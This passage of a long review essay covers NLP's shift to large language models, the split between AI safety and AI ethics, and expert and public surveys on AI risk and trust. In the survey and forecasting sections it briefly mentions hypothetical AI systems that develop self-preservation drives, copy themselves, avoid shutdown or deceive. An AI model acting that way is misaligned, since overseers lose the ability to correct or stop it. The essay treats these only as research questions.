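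The argument continued in July 2026, when Philip Resnik gave a keynote at ACL. In the summary reproduced in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, Resnik says the field is suffering a "success catastrophe", in which researchers neglect older knowledge for new methods, treat language as a way to get information into and out of AI systems, and put students' job prospects ahead of adding to knowledge. Earlier fashions passed, but Resnik fears this one won't, because the methods need enormous resources and a few organisations hold the power. In the same post, the linguist Mark Liberman compares the field's research communities to migrating herds, which have dwindled almost to extinction before and then grown again.

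The association still includes linguists. ACL (2026) reports that the meeting had a special symposium on linguistics and NLP "in the LLM Era". The meeting also received 12,148 submissions, and the organisers rejected over 100 papers they had already accepted because those papers cited literature that doesn't exist. This lends some support to Resnik's complaint that the number of papers has overwhelmed peer review.

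### An older boundary inside AI

AI researchers were arguing about what counted as real science in their field well before ChatGPT. In *Thinking science with thinking machines*, the sociologist Hoffman (2015) describes two neighbouring AI labs at an American university. Hoffman observed the labs from 2004 to 2007, attended more than 200 meetings and interviewed every member.

One lab, which Hoffman calls the Deep Reasoning Group, used mostly federal money to write programs that reason by analogy. Its members kept basic research separate from applications and put it first, a habit Hoffman calls *partitioning*. The other, the Clever Minds Lab, built search tools and sought ties with companies. Its members often put applications first (*flipping*), arguing that useful technology leads to better theory, or denied that the two could be separated (*collapsing*). They also partitioned when it suited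 them, moving saleable programs to a separate unit so that a student could remain a student. Members of each lab doubted that their neighbours did real science.

A researcher in the first lab considered an Air Force project basic research, but DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded it, judged it too applied and ended it. Because the labels had consequences like this, Hoffman rejects the idea that the boundary is mere propaganda, but also denies that it marks a fixed difference between two kinds of knowledge.

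Hoffman's study helps to explain how Bender, Goldberg and Mortensen can describe the same association so differently. Each of them is also recommending how to run it. But their dispute doesn't follow the line between basic and applied research. Bender welcomes applied work such as building a translation program, and she assigns to AI the basic question of what human-like reasoning consists of. The two labs Hoffman studied also had different sponsors, so both could carry on, whereas authors at ACL share a pool of reviewers, and a paper that meets one reviewer's standard can fail another's. A study of two labs also doesn't explain why one kind of research came to dominate a whole field.

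### What researchers said about the change

Two sets of interviews describe how that happened. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) conducted the first, interviewing 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. They chose a varied initial group and asked those people to suggest others. All the interviewees had at least three relevant publications and all but one worked in the United States, so the study largely leaves out researchers in other countries and those who left the field early.

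For the second, Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers, from students to startup founders. Its reporter said in Curious For Living's *I wrote an oral history of how LLMs ate NLP, AMA* (2025) that the aim was to record how the upheaval felt, not to report findings. Neither group is a random sample, so the interviews show what happened to some people but not how common it was.

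Julian Michael, who led the 2022 survey, told Quanta that many projects were "dropped on the floor" when BERT came out in 2018. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 on tasks from recent doctoral theses and thought five years of a student's work could now be reproduced in a month. The linguist Tom McCoy said that ChatGPT had eliminated "entire types of research, not just specific projects". Gururaja and colleagues interviewed someone whose peers from linguistics departments had left NLP because its focus on machine learning alienated them.

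Computing costs came up in both sets of interviews. One researcher worried about "an upper class of AI" whose models everyone else would have to use without being able to reproduce them. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria told Quanta that the barrier to entry had become lower in one way, because people can now probe a model without knowing its design in detail, but higher in another, because they need access to a lot of computing power.

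Companies influenced research in several ways. Nazneen Rajani, then at the AI company Hugging Face, said that after ChatGPT came out, her employer dismissed some of its research team and told the rest to work on training language models. Tal Linzen found it confusing to pretend that a conversation is scientific when some participants have a stake in a company that might be worth $50 billion. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Copenhagen survey, dropped the idea of another benchmark because testing GPT-3 seemed like "product testing for free".

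### What the publication counts show

The change was large, though its size depends on how papers are counted. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found 5 ACL papers on the topic "large language models" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. By their figures, ACL accepted 1,651 papers in 2022 and 4,547 in 2025, so the topic's share rose from 0.3% to about 10%. Across the five conferences they studied, 1,296 papers in 2025 were on this topic, but 3,720 had keywords that included the phrase "language model". Within research on the models' limitations at ACL, uncertainty was the only topic with a statistically significant rise, according to *LLLMs* (2025). Its share grew from 5–6% in mid-2022 to over 10% by late 2024.

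Some older topics shrank, at least relative to the rest. The number of ACL papers on machine translation has been roughly flat since 2022, so their share fell by nearly two thirds as the conference grew. In research on African languages, *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) counts 25 papers on labelling parts of speech in 2020 and 8 in 2024, while papers on generating text rose from 14 in 2022 to 40 in 2024. By contrast, *Drift Inspector* (2026), which presents a tool for tracking topics in NLP papers, reports that the share of papers in the main group on retrieval (finding relevant documents) rose from 0.7% in 2020 to 3.3% in 2025. That growth came from newer methods, many linked to language models, rather than classic document search.

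Researchers have also changed where they publish. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) followed 4,181 established NLP authors. The share of their papers at ACL's conferences and journals fell from nearly 80% in 2020 to 63% in 2025, while the share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31%. Jurgens, who was a program chair of ACL 2026, attributes this more to changing publishing habits than to changing topics. One incentive is recognition, as Jurgens estimates that a paper at a machine learning conference gets 75% to 118% more citations than it would have got at an ACL one.

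Nobody appears to have published comparable figures on funding by topic for 2025 or 2026.

### Belief, money or success

Researchers may have moved to language models because they came to believe the models understand language, because money and computers were available for that work, or because the models performed so well.

In both the 2022 survey and the Copenhagen survey, researchers' beliefs about whether language models understand were correlated with their research preferences. But those beliefs don't explain well why the field as a whole moved toward scale. In 2022, researchers were evenly split on the question, and most thought the field already focused too much on scale, yet its focus on scale then grew much stronger.

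Some researchers came to believe in language models after seeing how well they performed. Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, told Quanta about giving GPT-3 logic questions to show colleagues that it was a "party trick". After repeated attempts, Potts had to admit to them that it was much more than that. Others started working on language models without being convinced of their abilities. Rogers recalled working on BERT as a young researcher because it was "what's trending".

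Funding has shaped the field before. Senior researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that DARPA once gave "patient money" without asking for specific results. One said a new director in 2001 began to demand measurements every year. Some interviewees regretted that ideas then lost support if they did not score well immediately, and neural networks, the basis of today's language models, were out of favour until about 2011. Today, access to computing helps explain which kind of work people do on language models. A university group that can't afford to train a large model can still write prompts for one and score its answers. Access to computing explains less well why researchers moved away from older tasks such as labelling parts of speech, which needed far less of it.

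Of the three causes, practical success fits the timing best. The topic grew rapidly at ACL in the year after ChatGPT's release, and Callison-Burch and McCoy both describe work that became pointless because a model could already do it. But success doesn't explain everything either. Most of the people Gururaja and colleagues asked said that researchers can solve a benchmark but rarely, if ever, the problem behind it. *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (Opitz, Wein and Schneider, 2024) names six areas in which NLP still draws on linguistics, even though models now write fluently without a part designed to handle grammar. Success also attracts money and changes minds, so the three causes reinforce one another.

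Comparing the number of papers on the same task across languages could help test whether researchers leave a task because models can do it. Suppose models label parts of speech correctly 97% of the time in English but only 70% of the time in a language with little written text. If researchers leave for that reason, papers on the task should become rarer for English but not for the other language. An equal fall in both would suggest that they left because of money, fashion or the pursuit of citations.

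To test whether money affects researchers' choice of topic, one could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant of computing time with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be alike in ability and opinions, so a later difference in their topics would probably be due to the computing time. To test the effect of belief, someone would have to ask the same researchers every year whether models understand language, and check whether their answers changed before or after their topics did. Jurgens has already linked 63,000 NLP papers to their authors, so only the yearly questionnaire is missing.

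## The split between AI safety and AI ethics over risk

In the 2022 survey, researchers who thought a text-only model could understand language were also more likely to see recent models as steps toward artificial general intelligence, the subject of many warnings about AI. But the two research communities that warn most about AI disagree about what the danger is. *AI safety* focuses on loss of control over AI systems and on catastrophic harm, while *AI ethics* focuses on fairness, accountability and the harm that AI does now. The two overlap, and they compete for money and attention.

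The split is partly over what "safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the view that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That definition would make AI ethics a branch of AI safety. They argue that the definition fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

### Four combinations of belief

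Whether models understand and whether they are dangerous are separate questions, so there are four combinations of answers. Three have well-known defenders. The closest to a defender of the fourth is an anonymous respondent to the survey of AI experts that Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe).

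| Do models understand? | Are they dangerous? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Geoffrey Hinton, who treats explaining jokes as a sign of understanding and argues that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation |
| Yes | No | Field's respondent, who credits models with "a broad understanding" but no motives or objectives |
| No | Yes | Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose 2021 paper denies that models understand language and warns of the harm they do |
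| No | No | Yann LeCun, who thinks that training on language alone will never approximate human intelligence and puts P(doom) below 1% |

The table combines two meanings of "dangerous". Hinton fears machines that people can't control, while Bender and Gebru fear biased systems and fluent text that readers trust too much. LeCun's low figure is for existential catastrophe, and he has never denied that biased data produce biased systems. If the table used Bender and Gebru's meaning, he might belong in their row.

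A system's danger can depend entirely on what it does. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They rated "dangerous capabilities", such as deception, persuasion, weapons development and self-proliferation, as the most severe risk. The definition covers harm from malicious users, systems with the wrong goals or failures, and does not mention understanding. If a model helps someone write working malware, the damage is the same whether or not the model understands what malware is.

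Views about understanding still affect what people expect to go wrong, but neither view consistently makes people more worried. People who think models lack understanding, and therefore fail in unfamiliar situations, may worry less about a model outwitting its developers and more about a hospital relying on one too heavily. Others may find it reassuring to think that models do understand, because a system that has learned from human writing might interpret people's goals better.

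The experts' ratings also mix the two communities' concerns. The panel gave five risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. These included dangerous capabilities, as well as environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The figures are averages, so they could conceal two camps. If half of a panel put one risk at 30% and another at zero, and the other half did the reverse, both risks would average 15%. The panel's threshold for catastrophe was also a loss of more than $100 billion, which is far below extinction.

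### Field's survey of AI experts

Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 people took part. Most of the safety researchers among them came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and their answers show which beliefs about danger go together. Field calls one group of beliefs the "controllable tool" view, according to which future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. None of the statements was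 about understanding, so the survey can't show directly whether beliefs about understanding go with beliefs about danger.

The two views are groups of statements, not of people. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents drew on both views. About 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% thought both.

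Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. About 63% had at most heard of the term, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) Respondents who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, 15% (only three or four respondents) thought that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

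### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, but the safety researchers in the sample make this hard to judge. All nine of their average ratings are multiples of one seventh, so there were probably seven of them. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a correlation of −0.39 between being a safety researcher and calling the risks overstated, which is stronger than the correlation for familiarity. Safety researchers also know the terms of their own field, so they could account for some of the link between familiarity and concern about risk. Field would have to repeat the analysis without them to find out whether familiarity matters among everyone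 else.

A stronger correlation would still not show the direction of influence. People may be unconcerned because they haven't encountered the arguments, or they may skip the literature because its claims seem far-fetched. People who know a subject's vocabulary also tend to believe in the subject, whether or not it is sound. Astrologers know more than others about horoscopes, just as epidemiologists know more about epidemics, and a survey like this one could not be used to distinguish the two cases. People can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. About 51% of Field's respondents expected drives toward self-preservation to emerge in advanced AI, although most didn't know the term "instrumental convergence".

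An experiment can separate cause from effect by giving people the arguments and seeing whether their opinions change. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention catastrophic risk. Opinions barely changed, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading, and each read a single short passage rather than a body of literature.

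*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a larger effect from an hour of argument at a Harvard book talk. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments. Among the 89 audience members polled both before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

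The result supports part of Field's explanation, since the arguments worried newcomers. But familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the talk, and by the end the less familiar were more worried than the more familiar. The sample may explain why this pattern differs from Field's. The book was called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who had already read the arguments and dismissed them had little reason to come. The audience may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two people running the study.

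### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the split by looking at whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75 and count as mixed. They scored each author the same way by combining that author's papers.

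They then measured *homophily*, the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. If four safety researchers and four ethics researchers have ten co-authorship ties, eight of them within the groups, homophily is 80%. Ties formed at random would give about 43%, because 12 of the 28 possible pairs are within a group.

Roytburg and Miller report a homophily of 83.1% among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. This can't be right, because 51% of these authors worked on both. Also, an author who works only on safety can't have co-written any of these papers with an author who works only on ethics, because the joint paper would count toward both of their scores.

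Roytburg and Miller probably assigned mixed authors to the side they were closer to, because the three published figures fit together exactly if every author was on one side or the other. Homophily was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. For each tie between the groups, there were therefore 73.5/26.5 = 2.77 ties within safety and 68.2/31.8 = 2.14 within ethics. That makes 4.91 ties within groups out of 5.91, or 83.1%.

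Their method also makes co-authors look alike. Two people who write all their papers together always get the same score, so homophily would be high even if researchers chose partners without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they shuffled the authors' labels, but shuffling also removes this built-in similarity. It would be fairer to classify each author by the papers they wrote without the co-author in question.

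They also warn that the connection between the fields is fragile. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. The figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled, so nearly all of this concentration arises because a few people in the co-authorship network write with many others. Better evidence of a gap comes from the share of safety-ethics author pairs who can reach each other in five steps or fewer. That share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, though the similarity of co-authors' scores could account for part of that difference too.

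Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, covering both safety and ethics, compared with 51% of the authors who had written more than one paper. Both figures are approximate, because one stray keyword could cause a paper or an author to be counted as mixed. But they suggest that many researchers write about both subjects in separate papers, and that the division is sharper between papers than between people.

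### Shared problems

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied whether AI safety and AI ethics papers discuss each other's field. They classified papers by source, not by keyword. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how much it combined ideas from both fields.

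By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without examining how they relate, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 mainly attacked the other field (26 ethics papers and six safety papers). Some of the ethics papers drew a view about risk directly from doubts about what AI systems can do, arguing that fears about loss of control are based on abilities that the systems often lack.

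Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a *deliberate* refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper on a narrow technical fault may have no reason to mention fairness. The scores are also uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers themselves, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the language model's. Agreement improved partly because they changed their own scores when they found the model's reasons persuasive.

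The fields have more problems in common than these figures suggest. Researchers in both study how to explain a system's decisions, prevent misuse and teach a system human values. They also doubt that tests measure what they are supposed to. An ethics paper argues that many benchmarks never define what they measure, while a safety paper warns that a tool for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true may be detecting the word "not". Mitchell and Krakauer described the same weakness in tests of understanding. A safeguard from one field can also cause a problem studied in the other, as when methods for reducing toxic language make a model's predictions more biased against marginalised groups.

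For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting most of them through a conference meant to bring the fields together. Researchers from technical, social, governance and philosophical backgrounds rated four risks, including human extinction. Their ratings differed little by discipline. Governance researchers thought the risks were more imminent, but researchers across disciplines largely agreed on how serious each one was.

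The disciplines differed more over evidence. Technical researchers saw less advantage than social researchers did in studying how AI affects people, as opposed to using methods such as automated tests. Technical researchers also collaborated least with other disciplines. One philosopher said that the two communities' methods differ but that "the mental structure is the same". A governance researcher noticed an imbalance at the conference, where "the safety groups have money and presence". People who attend such a conference are probably more willing than most to work with the other side, so the study may understate the hostility between the fields.

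### The culture of AI safety

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) try to explain the safety community's beliefs by examining its institutions. They trace the community to three overlapping sets of ideas: effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future; and the study of threats to humanity's existence. They examine four ways the community spreads and develops these ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

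Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, then an online forum, and eventually takes a job building language models to reduce the risks from AI. The same community shapes the student's reading, career and sense of what matters. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the community's causes, before his company went bankrupt.

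This account affects how much weight the AI safety community's agreement deserves. If 40 people fear AI because they have all read the same three authors, their agreement is weaker evidence than 40 independent judgments would be, though those authors may still be right. The AI ethics community has its own conferences and shared texts, so a study of its culture could raise the same question.

The community has said little in reply. When someone posted the paper's introduction on LessWrong, a forum influential among safety researchers, the only criticism in the comments was that it was hard to read and its main point hard to find. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives a better reason for the field to have its own standards, though it was not written in answer to Ahmed and colleagues. Most AI research reports average performance, and by that measure a system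 that succeeds 99.9% of the time looks excellent. A safety researcher has to worry about the other 0.1%, which could include a catastrophe. On this view, two researchers can accept the same test result and draw opposite conclusions because one is asking how well the system usually works and the other how badly it could fail.

Navaie's own evidence also gives some support to the critics. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment (making AI systems' goals compatible with human values), none cited an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers are too few to describe a field, but a close-knit community needs outside checks above all. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* likewise suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths.

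### When sceptics and the concerned work together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one that ran for eight weeks in 2023. The participants were 11 "sceptics", nine of them generalist forecasters with very good records, and 11 "concerned" experts, found through the effective altruism community and the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31.

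The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, so even some of that fall had little to do with the discussions.

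The sceptics had spent two working weeks on the subject and could summarise the other side's arguments well, yet they remained unconvinced. This is the strongest evidence against unfamiliarity with the arguments as a general explanation for the disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

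The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction. The sceptics argued from the world's usually slow pace of change and distrusted arguments with many logical steps. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI, also traces disagreement over existential risk to beliefs about causes rather than moral values.

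The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. For one typical pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A single question could hardly narrow it much more, because anyone who expected the answer to bring them close to the other side's view should already have moved in that direction.

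Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them about whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

The two groups' estimates were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Many sceptics also considered their own estimates for this century worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying warranted the same policies as a 25% chance.

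## Expert disagreement and public trust

Most people outside these professions encounter the experts' arguments only in news reports, in conversation or through a chatbot. Their opinions differ widely from the experts' on whether AI will do good, but only slightly on whether it could ever have experiences.

### A wide gap over benefits

In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 US adults. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the public, 51% felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but only 15% of the experts did. These questions were about AI's effects, so the answers don't show what either group thinks about machine understanding.

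The experts' figure depends on whom Pew Research Center counted as an expert. Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so Pew listed people who had presented or published at any of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. These included the machine learning conference NeurIPS, two conferences on AI ethics (FAccT and AIES), and trade events such as the AI Summit New York. Few people answered the first invitations, so Pew later offered $25. About 13% of the 7,933 people on its mailing list took part.

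Pew would have surveyed a different group of experts if it had used a different list of conferences. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper, criticises another survey of AI researchers for leaving out the FAccT and AIES conferences. Mitchell ignored an invitation to that survey, and suspects that such emails mostly attract junior people and those keen to be heard. Pew included both conferences, but its 56% figure combines answers from people who study the harms of AI and people who sell it.

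The public survey also had a response problem. Its response rate was only 3%, counting everyone who declined to join Pew's standing panel or later left it. But Pew knows the age, education and other characteristics of American adults and can weight the answers to match, whereas it has no such figures for AI experts. The expert results represent only the experts who replied, as Brian Kennedy explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A*.

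The experts' overall figure of 56% depends partly on the sample's gender balance. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country, which implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%.

Experts' jobs may explain more of the gap. About 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. People who work on AI have reason to expect to gain from it, but they may also know more about what it can do, and the survey can't separate these explanations. Their views also seem to depend on where they work. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies.

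Pew's newer surveys cover only the public. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that in February 2026, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect and 40% a negative one. The 16% is not strictly comparable with the earlier 17%, because the published questions in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) refer to "society", while the earlier survey referred to the United States. The question about feelings kept its wording, and in June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, almost the same as in 2024. For experts, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still relies on Pew's answers from 2024, although AI has changed a lot since then.

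The same report compares forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts usually expected faster progress than the public did, but the public thought it more likely that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2030.

### A narrow gap over experience

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults whether AI could have subjective experience. The survey defined this as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. The table gives the median answers from their paper, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025).

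| Probability that AI systems | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| will have it by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| will have it by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| will never have it | 10% | 25% |

Researchers and the public did not differ significantly in their forecasts of when such systems will exist, though the public gave "never" a higher probability. The average answers for 2024 were 12% for researchers and 16% for the public, much higher than the medians. So a minority in each group thought it fairly likely that some system already had experiences.

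Experience and understanding are different. A dog can feel pain without understanding a sentence, and of the four senses of "understanding", only conscious grasp requires experience. The researchers' 1% is therefore not an estimate of the probability that models understand language.

The public links subjective experience to ability more closely than researchers do. Most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to match people as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list for which a majority of the researchers thought this. Some readers may take a good novel by a model as a sign of an inner life, while most researchers would not.

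In a survey cited by Millière and Buckner, 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. This does not mean that two thirds of Americans believe ChatGPT is conscious, because a person who sees a small chance that it is might reasonably choose an answer just above zero on a scale of degrees. The result can therefore be consistent with the public's median estimate of 5%. If 67 people out of 100 put the probability at 5% and the other 33 put it at zero, the median would be 5%, and 67% would have attributed at least a little consciousness to ChatGPT.

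### Whether distrust comes from ignorance

Many AI researchers have their own explanation for public distrust. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of those invited. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports the survey, gives a higher response rate of 7.6% because it counts everyone who began the questionnaire.

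Like Pew, the team found a large gap between researchers and the public over AI's benefits. About 87% of researchers thought the benefits matched or outweighed the risks, compared with 57% in a survey of the British public. Over a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of researchers, saw no way AI might improve people's lives. Yet both groups most often chose the same three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and were surveyed in 2024, while the public survey covered British adults in 2023.

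When researchers were asked what one thing worried them most, about 3% named existential risk and 5% named the public's poor understanding of AI. One respondent was troubled that people fail to see that current AI is "not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Experts disagree about that claim, but the respondent treated it as a fact the public had failed to learn.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), a longer report on the survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, concludes that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, explains in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* that researchers who hold this model assume people distrust AI because they know too little about it. This belief is convenient for experts because it implies that they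 only need to teach the public and don't have to change anything else.

Modhvadia's evidence against the model comes from a survey by her institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In November 2024, the two institutes asked 3,513 UK residents about particular uses of AI instead of AI in general, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025). Black and Asian respondents were much more concerned than others about some uses, such as facial recognition in policing, which affects them disproportionately. People don't need technical training to have that concern. NatCen, the research organisation whose panel supplied the respondents, reports that 65% would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal to a human against its decisions, and 61% if they could find out how it reached them.

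Other findings also suggest that ignorance and fear do not fully explain public attitudes to AI. ITI (2025), an association for translators, summarises a survey in which 64% worried that doctors would rely too heavily on AI to detect cancer, even though cancer detection was among the uses people liked best. Researchers quoted by King's College London in 2026 found that many people are both favourable towards AI and worried about it.

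Some disagreements between experts and the public would also remain however much the public was taught. When asked to choose between accurate systems and systems whose decisions can be explained, the British public favoured explanation, while AI researchers cared less about it. Someone whose loan application is rejected by a computer may know that the system is right 95% of the time and still want to know the reason. That person and the system's designer could agree on all the statistics but disagree about what people are owed.

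This evidence weakens the deficit model without refuting it. The British survey did find gaps in knowledge: 61% had heard of large language models, but only 18% knew that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. It didn't test whether people become more trusting when they learn more, but American trends offer a rough check. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 40% to 48%, and the share using chatbots rose from about a third to about half, but enthusiasm did not rise. Adults under 30 are also more likely than those over 50 to expect AI to harm society (48% to 37%), though younger people use it more. Using a chatbot is not the same as knowing how it works, but if unfamiliarity caused the distrust, we would expect at least some improvement in attitudes.

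### Whether visible disagreement lowers trust

If ignorance isn't the main cause, public arguments between experts might be. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people read conflicting expert statements about AI and then reported how much they trusted anyone. The Harvard book talk came close, because the audience heard two speakers disagree, but Kestin and Soares measured estimates of the chance of extinction, not trust.

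A useful experiment would have to distinguish trust in AI researchers from trust in chatbots, because hearing Bender and Bubeck disagree might lower either or both. Less trust in chatbots could be an improvement for someone who had been accepting their medical advice without checking it. One group of participants could read a statement by an expert who says that language models understand, a second group a statement by one who says they don't, and a third group both. A fourth group could read both statements and an explanation that the two experts use the word "understand" differently. If trust fell in the third group but not in the fourth, the explanation would have prevented the drop.

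Suppose half of the people who read a single expert trusted AI researchers, compared with 45% of those who read experts who disagreed. An experiment would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Field's experiment with short readings had about 22 in each group.

Pew's figures suggest that politics can affect trust more than anything experts do. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period. Supporters of both parties lived through the same arguments among experts, so those arguments can't easily explain why their trust moved in opposite directions. However, these figures measure trust in the government, and trust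 in AI researchers may change differently.

### How the dispute changes on its way to the public

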